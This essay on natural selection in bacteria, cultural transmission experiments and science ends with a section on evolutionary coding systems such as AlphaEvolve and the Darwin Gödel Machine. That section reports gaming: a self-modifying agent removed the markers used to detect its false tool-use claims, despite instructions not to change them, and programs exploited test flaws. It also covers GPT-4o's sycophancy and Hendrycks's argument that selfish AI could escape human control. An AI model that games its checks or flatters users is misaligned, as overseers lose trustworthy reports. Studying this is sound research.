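In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich reported that *E. coli* could evolve citrate use much faster than Lenski's population had. When citrate was the only carbon source, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations. The team also followed Lenski's procedure but waited a week between transfers instead of a day, and the trait appeared after one or two transfers in several independent experiments. The mutations were of the same general kind as those in Lenski's population. Minnich and Hovde restate the case in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+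 phenotype* (2025).

Minnich and Hovde conclude that citrate use did not depend on a special history. Extra copies of *citT* arise often but are easily lost, and Minnich and Hovde argue that Lenski's daily cycle favored these copies for only part of each day. John Roth and Sophie Maisnier-Patin, who used extra gene copies to explain Cairns's results with starving bacteria, agree that this intermittent selection delayed the evolution of citrate use.

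Lenski and others reply that these experiments are not relevant to how the trait arose in the long-term experiment, because the selection was different. In the 2018 review, he and his co-authors describe the selection needed to obtain the new mutants as "prolonged, intense, and focused". The growth measurements from 2012 support this reply. A bacterium with a single copy of the new arrangement took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, which weekly transfers would allow but daily ones would not.

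The two groups also used different strains. The CitT protein exports a molecule such as succinate for each citrate it brings in, so a cell wastes much of the food unless it can take the succinate back. Van Hofwegen's team used K-12, which can do this. According to Minnich and Hovde, Lenski's strain, B, cannot, because it has a five-letter deletion in a control gene, so it needed another mutation to compensate. If they are right, an accident in the strain's past made citrate use harder to evolve. That would also be contingency, but it cannot explain why only one of the twelve populations evolved the trait, since they all inherited the deletion.

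Minnich and Hovde estimate the combined probability of the two mutations at about 1 in 10¹⁴, which they say is consistent with one success after 33,000 generations. But this estimate does not explain why bacteria from later generations were more likely to evolve citrate use in the replays, or why the plasmid worked better in one lineage than in the others. *E. coli* evolves citrate use easily under strong, sustained selection, but under Lenski's conditions it depended on the lineage's earlier evolution.

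### Other replay experiments

Most experiments of this kind find both repetition and divergence. Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 studies of 17 species, chosen for their variety. Populations that started alike usually adapted in similar ways, but they differed more in their genes than in their fitness. They also differed more when researchers tested them in conditions they had not evolved in.

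Selection can sometimes erase earlier differences. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and fed them the sugar maltose instead of glucose. Their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first but became similar within 1,000 generations. The survey suggests that populations converge less completely when they have been apart longer or their environments have differed more.

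More recent results on *E. coli* are similarly mixed. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) also reports frequent contingency, meaning that the benefit of some mutations depended strongly on earlier adaptive ones. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) report in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* that past evolution can restrict how far bacteria diversify.

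### What repeatability shows about mutation, goals and luck

Random mutation can lead to predictable results, so the similar outcomes in Lenski's populations do not show that mutations arise because they would help. A typical mutation rate in *E. coli* is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per DNA letter per generation. In a population that produces 500 million new cells a day, any particular letter will mutate about once every four days. Most helpful mutations still disappear by chance while rare, but the common types occur so often that selection has many opportunities to keep them.

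Repetition doesn't show that evolution has a goal either. Lenski's populations evolved in similar ways because they had the same ancestor, the same food and the same daily schedule. Nothing in the flasks describes a better bacterium, whereas Dawkins's program reached the same sentence in every run because he had stored it in advance.

Some repeated changes were not useful. Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, tested evolved bacteria from all twelve populations against 15 antibiotics that the bacteria had not encountered during the experiment. Resistance was lower than the ancestor's in 201 of 360 tests, the same in 114 and higher in 45. The decline was not significantly greater in populations with high mutation rates, so Lamrabet and colleagues think it was mainly a side effect of mutations that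 helped the bacteria in other ways.

Selection may play a large part even in an outcome that occurs only once. Chance affected when the mutations for citrate use arose and in which population, but they spread because they gave the bacteria access to more food. Even the very weak citrate use that the researchers engineered gave bacteria a measured advantage of 1 per cent over otherwise identical bacteria under the experiment's daily schedule.

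An outcome that looks like luck may also have a cause. In another of the twelve populations, one lineage died out even though its early members were fitter than those of the lineage that replaced it. When researchers replayed evolution from four early bacteria, those from the surviving lineage were more likely to acquire very beneficial mutations, because an interaction between mutations in two genes made further improvement easier for them.

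## A wheel experiment and the selection of ideas

Unlike Lenski's bacteria, people can often work out which changes would help them, so it is less clear whether selection explains how their tools and ideas improve. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* that tested whether a device could improve over several generations of users even if the later users understood it no better than the first.

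The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Each of its four spokes carried a sliding weight with 12 possible positions, which makes 12⁴ = 20,736 settings. The wheel spun more easily if the weights were close to the hub, and it got a better start if its centre of mass was above the hub and towards the downhill side. These two aims conflict, because shifting the centre of mass means moving at least one weight outwards.

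The experimenters arranged French university students in 14 chains of five:

1. Each student had five attempts to find a fast setting and saw the wheel's speed after each one.
2. The next student in the chain saw the last two settings and their speeds before starting.
3. After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster.

Students earned more if their own wheels and the next student's wheels were fast. On their last attempt, first-generation students' wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour. By the fifth generation the average was 145.7, about 70 per cent of the way to the maximum of about 154. The average score on the prediction test was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

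In another 14 chains, students also wrote the next student a short theory of what makes the wheel fast. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both the closeness of the weights and the centre of mass, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Those who inherited a theory about one property did better on test questions about it and worse on questions about the other.

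*Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) defines cumulative culture as the gradual accumulation of innovations across individuals and generations. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) reserves Darwin's phrase "descent with modification" for this kind of culture. Birds learn songs from other birds, and apes learn to crack nuts from other apes, but their techniques do not build up over time.

### How much the participants understood

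Critics have mostly questioned the flat test scores. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the French psychologist François Osiurak points out that the test had three answers, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", and that the third was always wrong. Someone guessing at random would therefore expect 3.3 out of 10 instead of 5. The third option would lower scores in every generation, so it would not by itself hide a rise, but the extra guessing could obscure a small one. Osiurak's team in Lyon built a copy of the wheel, removed the "no difference" option and found that understanding increased along with speed.

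Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the study in Gothenburg with 90 people. Speeds rose again, and test scores were unrelated to speed. However, the written theories, which the researchers marked out of 4, improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues consider the original test flawed because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare them. But everyone after the first person in each Gothenburg chain could read the previous person's theory, so some of the improvement may have come from copying a good one.

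In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd reply to Osiurak and his colleague Emanuelle Reynaud that they claim a technology can improve without a matching improvement in understanding, not that reasoning plays no role.

In a later experiment, reported in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex measured what reasoning adds by giving 900 people a computer version of the task. People in some chains saw a wheel. People in others saw only four sliders and did not know that these followed the wheel's physics. For a third group of chains, the computer shuffled the payoffs among the settings at random, so the result of one setting gave no clue to the result of any other.

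Payoffs rose even in the shuffled chains, by about 1.3 pence per generation on a scale from 0 to 40. Nobody could have found a better setting by reasoning, so the improvement must have come from keeping lucky finds. If a chain never lost its best setting, the best of 5 random tries would on average rank above five-sixths of all settings, and the best of 25 would rank above 96 per cent.

Slider chains that followed the physics earned about 11 pence more per attempt than the shuffled ones. Part of this lead was accidental, because people tend to start with balanced settings and balanced wheels always roll. When the researchers changed the task to remove this advantage, the lead fell to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. Seeing an actual wheel made no measurable difference to earnings. Reasoning therefore helped people find good settings sooner, but the chains could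 improve without it.

The same may be true outside the laboratory. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on a study of Hadza foragers, who hunt with bows, reports that sophisticated technology can apparently evolve without people fully understanding how it works.

### Campbell, Popper and Dawkins

The shuffled chains closely match a theory that the American psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960. Campbell argued that gains in knowledge require a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the selected ones. He called this "blind variation and selective retention". Variation can be blind in his sense without being random. A ship's radar sweeps the horizon in a fixed order, but the sweep is blind because the direction of the beam does not depend on where other ships are. Campbell also required that a new trial make no use of the direction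 of an earlier error. By that standard, someone who moves a weight further out because the last outward move helped is not searching blindly.

The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a process of conjectures and refutations, in which scientists propose a theory, test it as severely as they can, and look for a better one if it fails. He later compared this to natural selection, with the difference that a scientist can abandon a failed theory and survive. An animal that wrongly expects a snake to be harmless may die from its mistake. In 1974 Campbell used the name "evolutionary epistemology" for this approach to the study of knowledge.

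In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. Campbell and Popper wanted to explain how knowledge comes to fit the world, whereas a meme only has to be good at getting copied. It may be false or bad for the people who hold it, much as the distorting X chromosome spreads while harming male flies. Dawkins listed longevity, fertility and accurate copying as the qualities of a successful replicator, and acknowledged that accuracy was a problem for memes because people change ideas as they pass them on.

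### Variation with a purpose

In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, used the term "guided variation" for a process in which people learn a practice from others, adjust it towards what their own experience favors, and pass on the adjusted version. This process has no equivalent in random mutation. If the current average is x, experience favors the value H, and each person moves a fraction a of the way towards H, the average changes by a(H − x).

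Suppose that every farmer in a valley plants seeds 10 centimetres deep, that 20 would be better, and that each farmer moves 30 per cent of the way towards 20. If each then teaches one successor, the next generation starts at 13. Selection could not have produced this change, because the farmers all did the same thing and left the same number of successors. The Price equation splits a change in an average into a selection term and a transmission term, and here all 3 centimetres belong to the transmission term.

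The wheel chains have the same structure. Every student except the last had exactly one successor, however slow their wheels were, so no chain left more copies than another. If we compare each student's final wheel with the next student's, the whole gain is in the transmission term. But selection also occurred within each student's five attempts, because students could keep what had worked and abandon what had not. The transmission term may therefore contain much blind trial and error.

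The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 1980 that natural selection is a poor model of science. Scientists form hypotheses to explain particular puzzling facts, so their ideas are far more likely to be useful than random guesses. They also choose between theories deliberately, by standards such as how much each theory explains.

Directed guesses can save a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chemical compounds would treat a disease. A chemist who tests them in random order needs about 91 tests on average to find the first that works. If a theory narrows the search to 50 compounds that include 5 of the 10, the average falls to about 8.5.

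### Campbell's reply

Campbell had already answered this kind of objection in 1960. He agreed that people take shortcuts but argued that every shortcut relies on knowledge, which must originally have come from blind variation and selective retention. A man can find a gap in a fence by looking instead of feeling his way along it, but his eyes are a product of natural selection. Similarly, the chemist's theory survived while others failed. Campbell added that shortcuts usually involve some blind search of their own, as when people try out many useless ideas in their heads before acting on one.

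He may be right about where knowledge ultimately comes from, but the chemist's present guesses are still directed rather than blind. Of the 50 compounds chosen, 10 per cent work, compared with 1 per cent of all 1,000. The mutation hotspot in *Pseudomonas* was also a product of past selection, but it worked the same way whatever the state of the broth. By contrast, a chemist working on another disease would choose other compounds.

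Campbell's reply is also difficult to test. If someone solves a problem on the first attempt, a defender can say that the blind trials happened unconsciously or in an earlier generation. The slider experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers controlled whether the results of earlier trials contained a useful pattern, and people did better when there was one.

Still, in the revised slider task, knowing roughly which settings were good helped less as the settings improved, because the best ones were close to many at which the wheel did not roll at all. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex suggest that further progress then depends largely on keeping chance improvements. This supports a weaker version of Campbell's view, in which people guide their guesses as far as their knowledge allows and search more or less blindly beyond it.

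### Reconstruction and merging

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber objects to the idea of memes because people rarely copy ideas the way cells copy DNA. They usually reconstruct an idea from incomplete evidence, using what they already know. He asks us to imagine a chain of people who each glance at the previous person's drawing and reproduce it from memory. If the first drawing is a meaningless scribble, the errors accumulate until the last version looks nothing like the original. If it is a five-pointed star, someone who sees a badly drawn one will recognise it and draw a better one.

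Sperber calls forms like the star "attractors" because successive versions tend to move towards them. An attractor can keep a tradition stable even if people copy inaccurately. In many models of cumulative culture, however, improvements accumulate only if copying is accurate enough, similar to the error threshold in Dawkins's sentence-breeding program. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) does mention attraction as an alternative view.

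In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) tested reconstruction by giving people only partial or degraded information about their predecessors' solutions. The system still improved over generations, and the solutions became more alike. This fits Sperber's account but does not rule out selective retention, since keeping whatever works best would also make solutions more alike.

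An attractor changes the transmission term of the Price equation and may work against selection. Suppose listeners prefer to retell long stories, and this preference alone would add 2 minutes to the average length each generation. Each teller also moves a story a quarter of the way towards 10 minutes, a length that is easier to remember. The average stops rising at 16 minutes, because selection raises it to 18 and reconstruction then removes a quarter of the 8-minute excess, which returns it to 16. Someone who saw only the constant average might conclude that listeners had no preference.

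Ideas from separate traditions can also merge, as when an engineer combines a telephone with a camera. In 1948 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber contrasted the tree of life, whose branches keep dividing, with a tree of culture whose branches grow back together. The difference is one of degree, because finch species on Daphne Major interbreed and bacteria exchange plasmids, but no mammal can acquire a useful organ from an insect.

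We can apply the Price equation to a merger by crediting each parent idea with half a copy. If an idea that scores 10 combines with one that scores 20 to make a new idea that scores 30, the average score rises from 15 to 30. Neither parent left more copies than the other, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is 15. The equation holds for any set of numbers, so this doesn't show that ideas evolve by natural selection.

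### Ideas that spread without being true

Ideas may survive because people who believe them do not look for evidence against them. In a 2025 wheel experiment, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues gave 160 people one of four theories and another 40 no theory (*Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*). According to one of the theories, which was misleading, the wheel is faster when the vertical weights are further out than the horizontal ones.

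Nobody who started without a theory arrived at the misleading one after five attempts. But 30 per cent of those who had received it still gave it as their explanation at the end, although they saw the wheel's speed after every attempt and earned more for faster wheels. The correct theory also persisted. Nobody discovered it alone, but 45 per cent of those who received it gave it at the end.

People with a theory tried as many different settings as people without one, but they mostly tried settings that fitted the theory. On the final wheel, those with the misleading theory did about as well as those with none, so the mistake did too little noticeable harm to make them give it up.

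An appealing idea can even stop a population from improving. In *The emergence and cultural persistence of ineffective solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues asked 480 people to feed nine plants in a virtual field. Blue nutrients cost 2 units each, yellow 6 and red 10, and the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient. Each generation had three people. Everyone in the next generation saw their scores and written advice, then chose one of them to learn from.

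When the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points per generation. When the plants were coloured, scores did not measurably rise, and the most common solution was to match the nutrients to the colours of the flowers, using blue and red together for a purple flower. That solution cost about five times as much as the best one.

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such research, concludes that cumulative culture requires only the selective copying of successful solutions. The coloured plants are a counterexample. People with coloured plants chose to learn from the highest scorer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for those with grey plants, so their copying was at least as selective. However, only 52 per cent of the solutions they tried were unique, compared with 77 per cent for the grey-plant group. Selection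 had less variation to work on because so many people found the same idea appealing.

### The natural selection of bad science

Scientists test their ideas more carefully than most people do, but selection can also affect their testing methods. In a 2016 paper, *The natural selection of bad science*, Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled 100 laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into avoiding mistakes. A careful laboratory gets fewer false positives, meaning results that appear to confirm a false hypothesis, but it completes fewer studies. Laboratories gain credit for publishing, mainly for new positive results. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and one with a lot of credit founds a new laboratory that uses nearly the same methods.

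Only 10 per cent of the hypotheses in the model are true, and a study of a true one succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The chance of a false positive is 0.8/(1 + 0.2e), where e is effort, and the number of studies is proportional to 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. These formulas give the following results for a laboratory at the starting level of effort and one at the minimum:

| | Effort of 75 | Effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|
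| Relative number of studies | 0.62 | 1 |
| Chance that a false hypothesis appears true | 5% | 67% |
| Relative number of positive results | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many positive results, so its methods spread. When Smaldino and McElreath let effort evolve, it fell to the minimum. Having laboratories repeat one another's studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it, even though a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it got for a new finding. Nobody in the model cheats or tries to do poor work, but laboratories are selected for how much they publish rather than for whether their results are true.

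Smaldino and McElreath also examined reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences since the 1960s. On average, these studies had only about a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved over time. That fits the model but does not show that selection among laboratories was the cause, because researchers may use small samples for other reasons, such as lack of money.

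Later models suggest that the decline is avoidable. In 2019 Smaldino, Matthew Turner and Pablo Contreras Kallens found that false discoveries became less common if funders chose at random among proposals that met a standard of rigour. In 2021 Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin modelled laboratories that could spend effort on theory to pick hypotheses that were more likely to be true. This could restore careful methods even without replication. The original result therefore depends partly on the assumption, which Thagard had criticised, that hypotheses are chosen blindly.

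Changing the criterion also seems to change what gets published. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, so the new rule may not account for the whole difference. Sample sizes have also grown. R. Chris Fraley and colleagues reported in 2022 that most of the social and personality psychology journals they examined published studies with much better statistical power in 2019 than in 2011.

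### What the survival of a belief is evidence of

A belief's survival is evidence that it is true only if it would have been less likely to survive if false. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the belief's chance of surviving if true to its chance if false. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a careful laboratory's test passes 80 per cent of true hypotheses and 5 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 16. Passing raises the probability that a hypothesis is true from 10 to 64 per cent. For a careless laboratory, the ratio is only 1.2, and passing raises the probability to about 12 per cent.

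Popper rejected this reasoning because he denied that surviving tests makes a theory more probable. But his demand for severe tests makes sense in these terms, since a severe test is one that a false theory would probably fail.

An idea's survival can also be evidence of something other than its truth. A setting that lasts through several generations of wheel builders is probably fast, because each builder sees its speed, but the theory that comes with it may be wrong. The colour-matching solution survived because people found it appealing, so its popularity is almost no evidence of how well it feeds plants.

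A practice that has survived for centuries has probably worked well enough in the conditions where people used it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses manioc, a root that can be poisonous unless people prepare it properly. People can follow the traditional steps successfully without knowing why they work, but if their materials or surroundings change, they may not know which steps they can safely alter.

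The number of people who hold a belief matters less than how many of them tested it independently. If a thousand people copied it from one person without checking, it has passed only that person's test. But evidence can accumulate along a chain if people pass on both the belief and how strongly the evidence supports it. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes Beppu and Griffiths's result that if ideal reasoners each see a little evidence and pass on their full set of probabilities, the last one ends up with the same beliefs as a single reasoner who has seen all the evidence. For example, if five people each toss the same coin ten times and pass on the running totals, the fifth knows the totals for all 50 tosses. If they pass on only the opinion that the coin is biased, the fifth cannot tell whether that opinion rests on all 40 earlier tosses or only the first ten.

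## AI programs bred by software and AI products chosen by the market

In the wheel experiment, people proposed new settings and decided which ones to keep. In evolutionary coding systems, software does both. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, proposes changes to a computer program, and another program scores the results. People still choose the scoring criteria. The market selects AI more loosely, as firms and users keep some products and abandon others. Researchers disagree about whether this favors AI that serves people or AI that is merely good at spreading.

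### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known evolutionary coding system is AlphaEvolve, from Google's AI laboratory. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes how it combines two of the company's Gemini language models, a fast one that produces many suggestions and a more powerful one that produces better ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied the system to 67 mathematical problems. It works as follows:

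1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which runs each candidate program and gives it a score.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model, along with any expert advice.
3. The language model writes a modified version.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The higher-scoring programs go into a database, which supplies the parents for later rounds.

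Dawkins's sentence-breeding program bred only from the best copy. AlphaEvolve preserves variety, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). It can do this by keeping several separate populations or by considering features such as a program's length as well as its score.

For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for an answer, rather than evolving the answer itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score was the quality of the best mathematical object it found. It could start from the best object any earlier program had found, so under the same scoring rule, programs that made broad changes might do well at first and programs that made fine adjustments might do well later.

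Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75 per cent of more than 50 open problems and improved on it in 20 per cent. Georgiev and colleagues found that it sometimes performed poorly when the score did not rise smoothly towards a solution. Avida's populations failed similarly when only the hardest function earned a reward.

### A method with 48 multiplications

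AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The ordinary way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's search found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

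Such methods multiply a sum of entries from one matrix by a sum of entries from the other. One of Strassen's seven products is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), where a₁₁ is the top left entry of the first matrix. Adding and subtracting the products then gives the answer. Finding a method with 48 products requires coefficients for all these sums that make every entry of the answer correct.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the starting program can be an ordinary procedure that adjusts the coefficients step by step to reduce the error. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve then modified this procedure through 15 mutations, which changed how the procedure chose its starting values, measured error and made adjustments. The program that AlphaEvolve bred in this way then found the method.

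Saving one multiplication matters more when the entries are themselves large matrices. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices by repeatedly splitting them into a 4×4 grid of blocks, five times in all, takes 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications instead of 49⁵ (about 282 million), a saving of about 10 per cent. This count ignores additions, which also take time.

Mathematicians soon improved the method by transforming it into one that uses only ordinary fractions (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*). Their paper, revised in July 2026, mentions no general method with fewer than 48 multiplications. An earlier DeepMind system had found a 47-multiplication method for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

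Dumas and colleagues also note that Igor Kaporin announced a similar result in 2024. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls AlphaEvolve's method the first with 48 multiplications, but Kaporin's earlier announcement puts that in doubt. His method apparently differs from AlphaEvolve's, since according to later work that Dumas and colleagues cite, it cannot be rewritten without complex numbers.

A related problem is how fast the work grows as matrices get larger. If multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, the 48-multiplication method shows that ω is at most about 2.79, and more theoretical methods bring this upper limit much lower. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177, an improvement of about 0.000162. They first designed a better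 optimization procedure themselves, which gave about 0.000097 of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then refined the procedure, which gave the remaining 40 per cent or so.

### Informed proposals and discarded attempts

In AlphaEvolve, variation is directed. Georgiev and colleagues write that the language model's changes draw on the parent programs and the user's advice, and are "not random character flips". Unlike the mutation hotspot in *Pseudomonas*, the model proposes different changes if the user describes a different problem.

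Even so, most proposals do not lead to the best program. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

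Pelleriti and colleagues also reran ten times each the prompts that had produced 36 record-setting programs. The models almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical new program reached 76 per cent of the original's score. Lenski's bacteria likewise resembled one another more in fitness than in their exact mutations.

The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score. For some mathematical tasks, the researchers took a program from the middle of a run and tuned its settings with a standard statistical method, using only 24 trials. The tuned program matched or beat the run's best program in 13 of 15 cases. Much of the late progress in these runs could therefore have come from ordinary tuning.

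Georgiev and colleagues found that using only the most powerful models sometimes gave worse results than occasionally adding cheaper ones. They suggest that the cheaper models' proposals are worse on average but add variety.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. Unlike AlphaEvolve, whose language models edit other programs, it uses a coding agent that edits itself. The agent consists of a language model and software that lets the model read files, run commands and change code. After the agent attempts a set of programming tasks, a language model examines its failures and suggests an improvement. The agent then makes that improvement to its own software, leaving the underlying language model unchanged.

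The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system keeps an archive of agents that can still edit code, and favours parents with high scores and those with few offspring. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, as did some ancestors of the successful Avida programs. A version that always built on the latest agent improved much less.

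SWE-bench has since proved unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the widely used version. It found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, and that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 difficult problems it checked had tests that rejected correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues used the same language model throughout, so memorised answers alone are unlikely to explain the rise. But a score of 50 per cent does not mean the agent could fix half of all such problems in practice.

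### Systems in use in 2026

AlphaEvolve is still among the leading systems. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced that Google was offering it to cloud customers in a private preview. Google DeepMind claims in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that it now regularly uses the system to help design AI chips, and that the payments firm Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

AlphaEvolve has also slightly sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it depends on. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the program had found a faster way to divide up a calculation, which cut training time by 1 per cent.

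Open-source alternatives to AlphaEvolve include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. Another system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine under the same conditions. Nine problems provide only weak evidence of which system is best.

Newer systems also change parts of the process that AlphaEvolve keeps fixed. EvoX revises its search strategy during a run. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that TTT-Discover adjusts the language model itself to the problem. The model that produces new variation therefore changes along with the programs.

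### Programs that exploit the score

People choose the score, but a program can score well without doing what they want. They may not notice that they left out a requirement until a program violates it. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

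Pelleriti and colleagues found the same difficulty in problems from programming contests. The systems had selected programs by their scores on public tests, so the researchers rescored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, meaning their gains on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same private tests.

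Even when variation is blind, selection can produce programs that exploit a flaw in a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes an example from Charles Ofria, who helped create Avida. Ofria wanted to stop the programs in a population from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent, but the population's copying rate kept rising. Programs had evolved that copied themselves quickly only when they received their usual inputs, and the test environment supplied different ones.

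Ofria then made the test inputs like those the programs normally received. Some programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. None of the programs needed to represent the test or intend to evade it, because Ofria deleted those whose speed showed up in the test and the others multiplied.

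Informed variation can exploit a weakness more directly. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. They detected false claims by looking for special markers in the agents' output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them.

If a test is complete, a program can't pass it without meeting the requirement. For example, anyone can check a method for multiplying matrices by working out the algebra, and a method that passes is correct no matter how the search found it. Few requirements for a commercial AI product are that easy to check.

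### Hendrycks's argument that competition favors selfish AI

In his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, applied natural selection to AI as a whole. His argument has six main premises:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ from one another.
2. New systems will inherit traits from earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate successful designs.
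3. Some traits will help systems to spread more than others. Together with the first two premises, this means that natural selection applies to AI.
4. Competition between companies and between armed forces will push developers to give AI more power and independence, since those who hold back may lose to those who do not.
5. Natural selection tends to favor selfish traits, meaning those that help their carriers spread at the expense of others.
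6. The mechanisms that lead animals to cooperate will not protect people. Animals often help their relatives, but an AI's closest relatives are other AIs. Animals also exchange favours, but people may eventually have little to offer AI in return.

Hendrycks concludes that the most successful AI systems will probably be selfish and that people could lose control to them. "Selfish" does not imply intention here, just as it doesn't for the distorting X chromosome in fruit flies.

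The first three premises are plausible but prove little, because they are also true of cars and toasters. The conclusion depends mainly on the other three. The fourth is only sometimes true. Suppose a careful firm's sales grow by 20 per cent a year and a careless firm's by 30 per cent. If the careless firm also has a 20 per cent chance each year of an accident that halves its sales, its expected growth falls to 17 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 1.17), which is less than the careful firm's. But if strangers suffer the damage and the careless firm loses no customers, it still grows faster.

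The fifth premise depends on what determines how many copies of an AI people run. A product that harms its users will lose customers if they notice and can switch, but it may gain customers if they don't notice or if they like what harms them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The ratings had favored a trait OpenAI didn't want, but the company was able to remove it after noticing it.

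Users can also persuade a company to bring back a product it has dropped. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people objected, including some who had become attached to the old model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

### AI as a domestic animal

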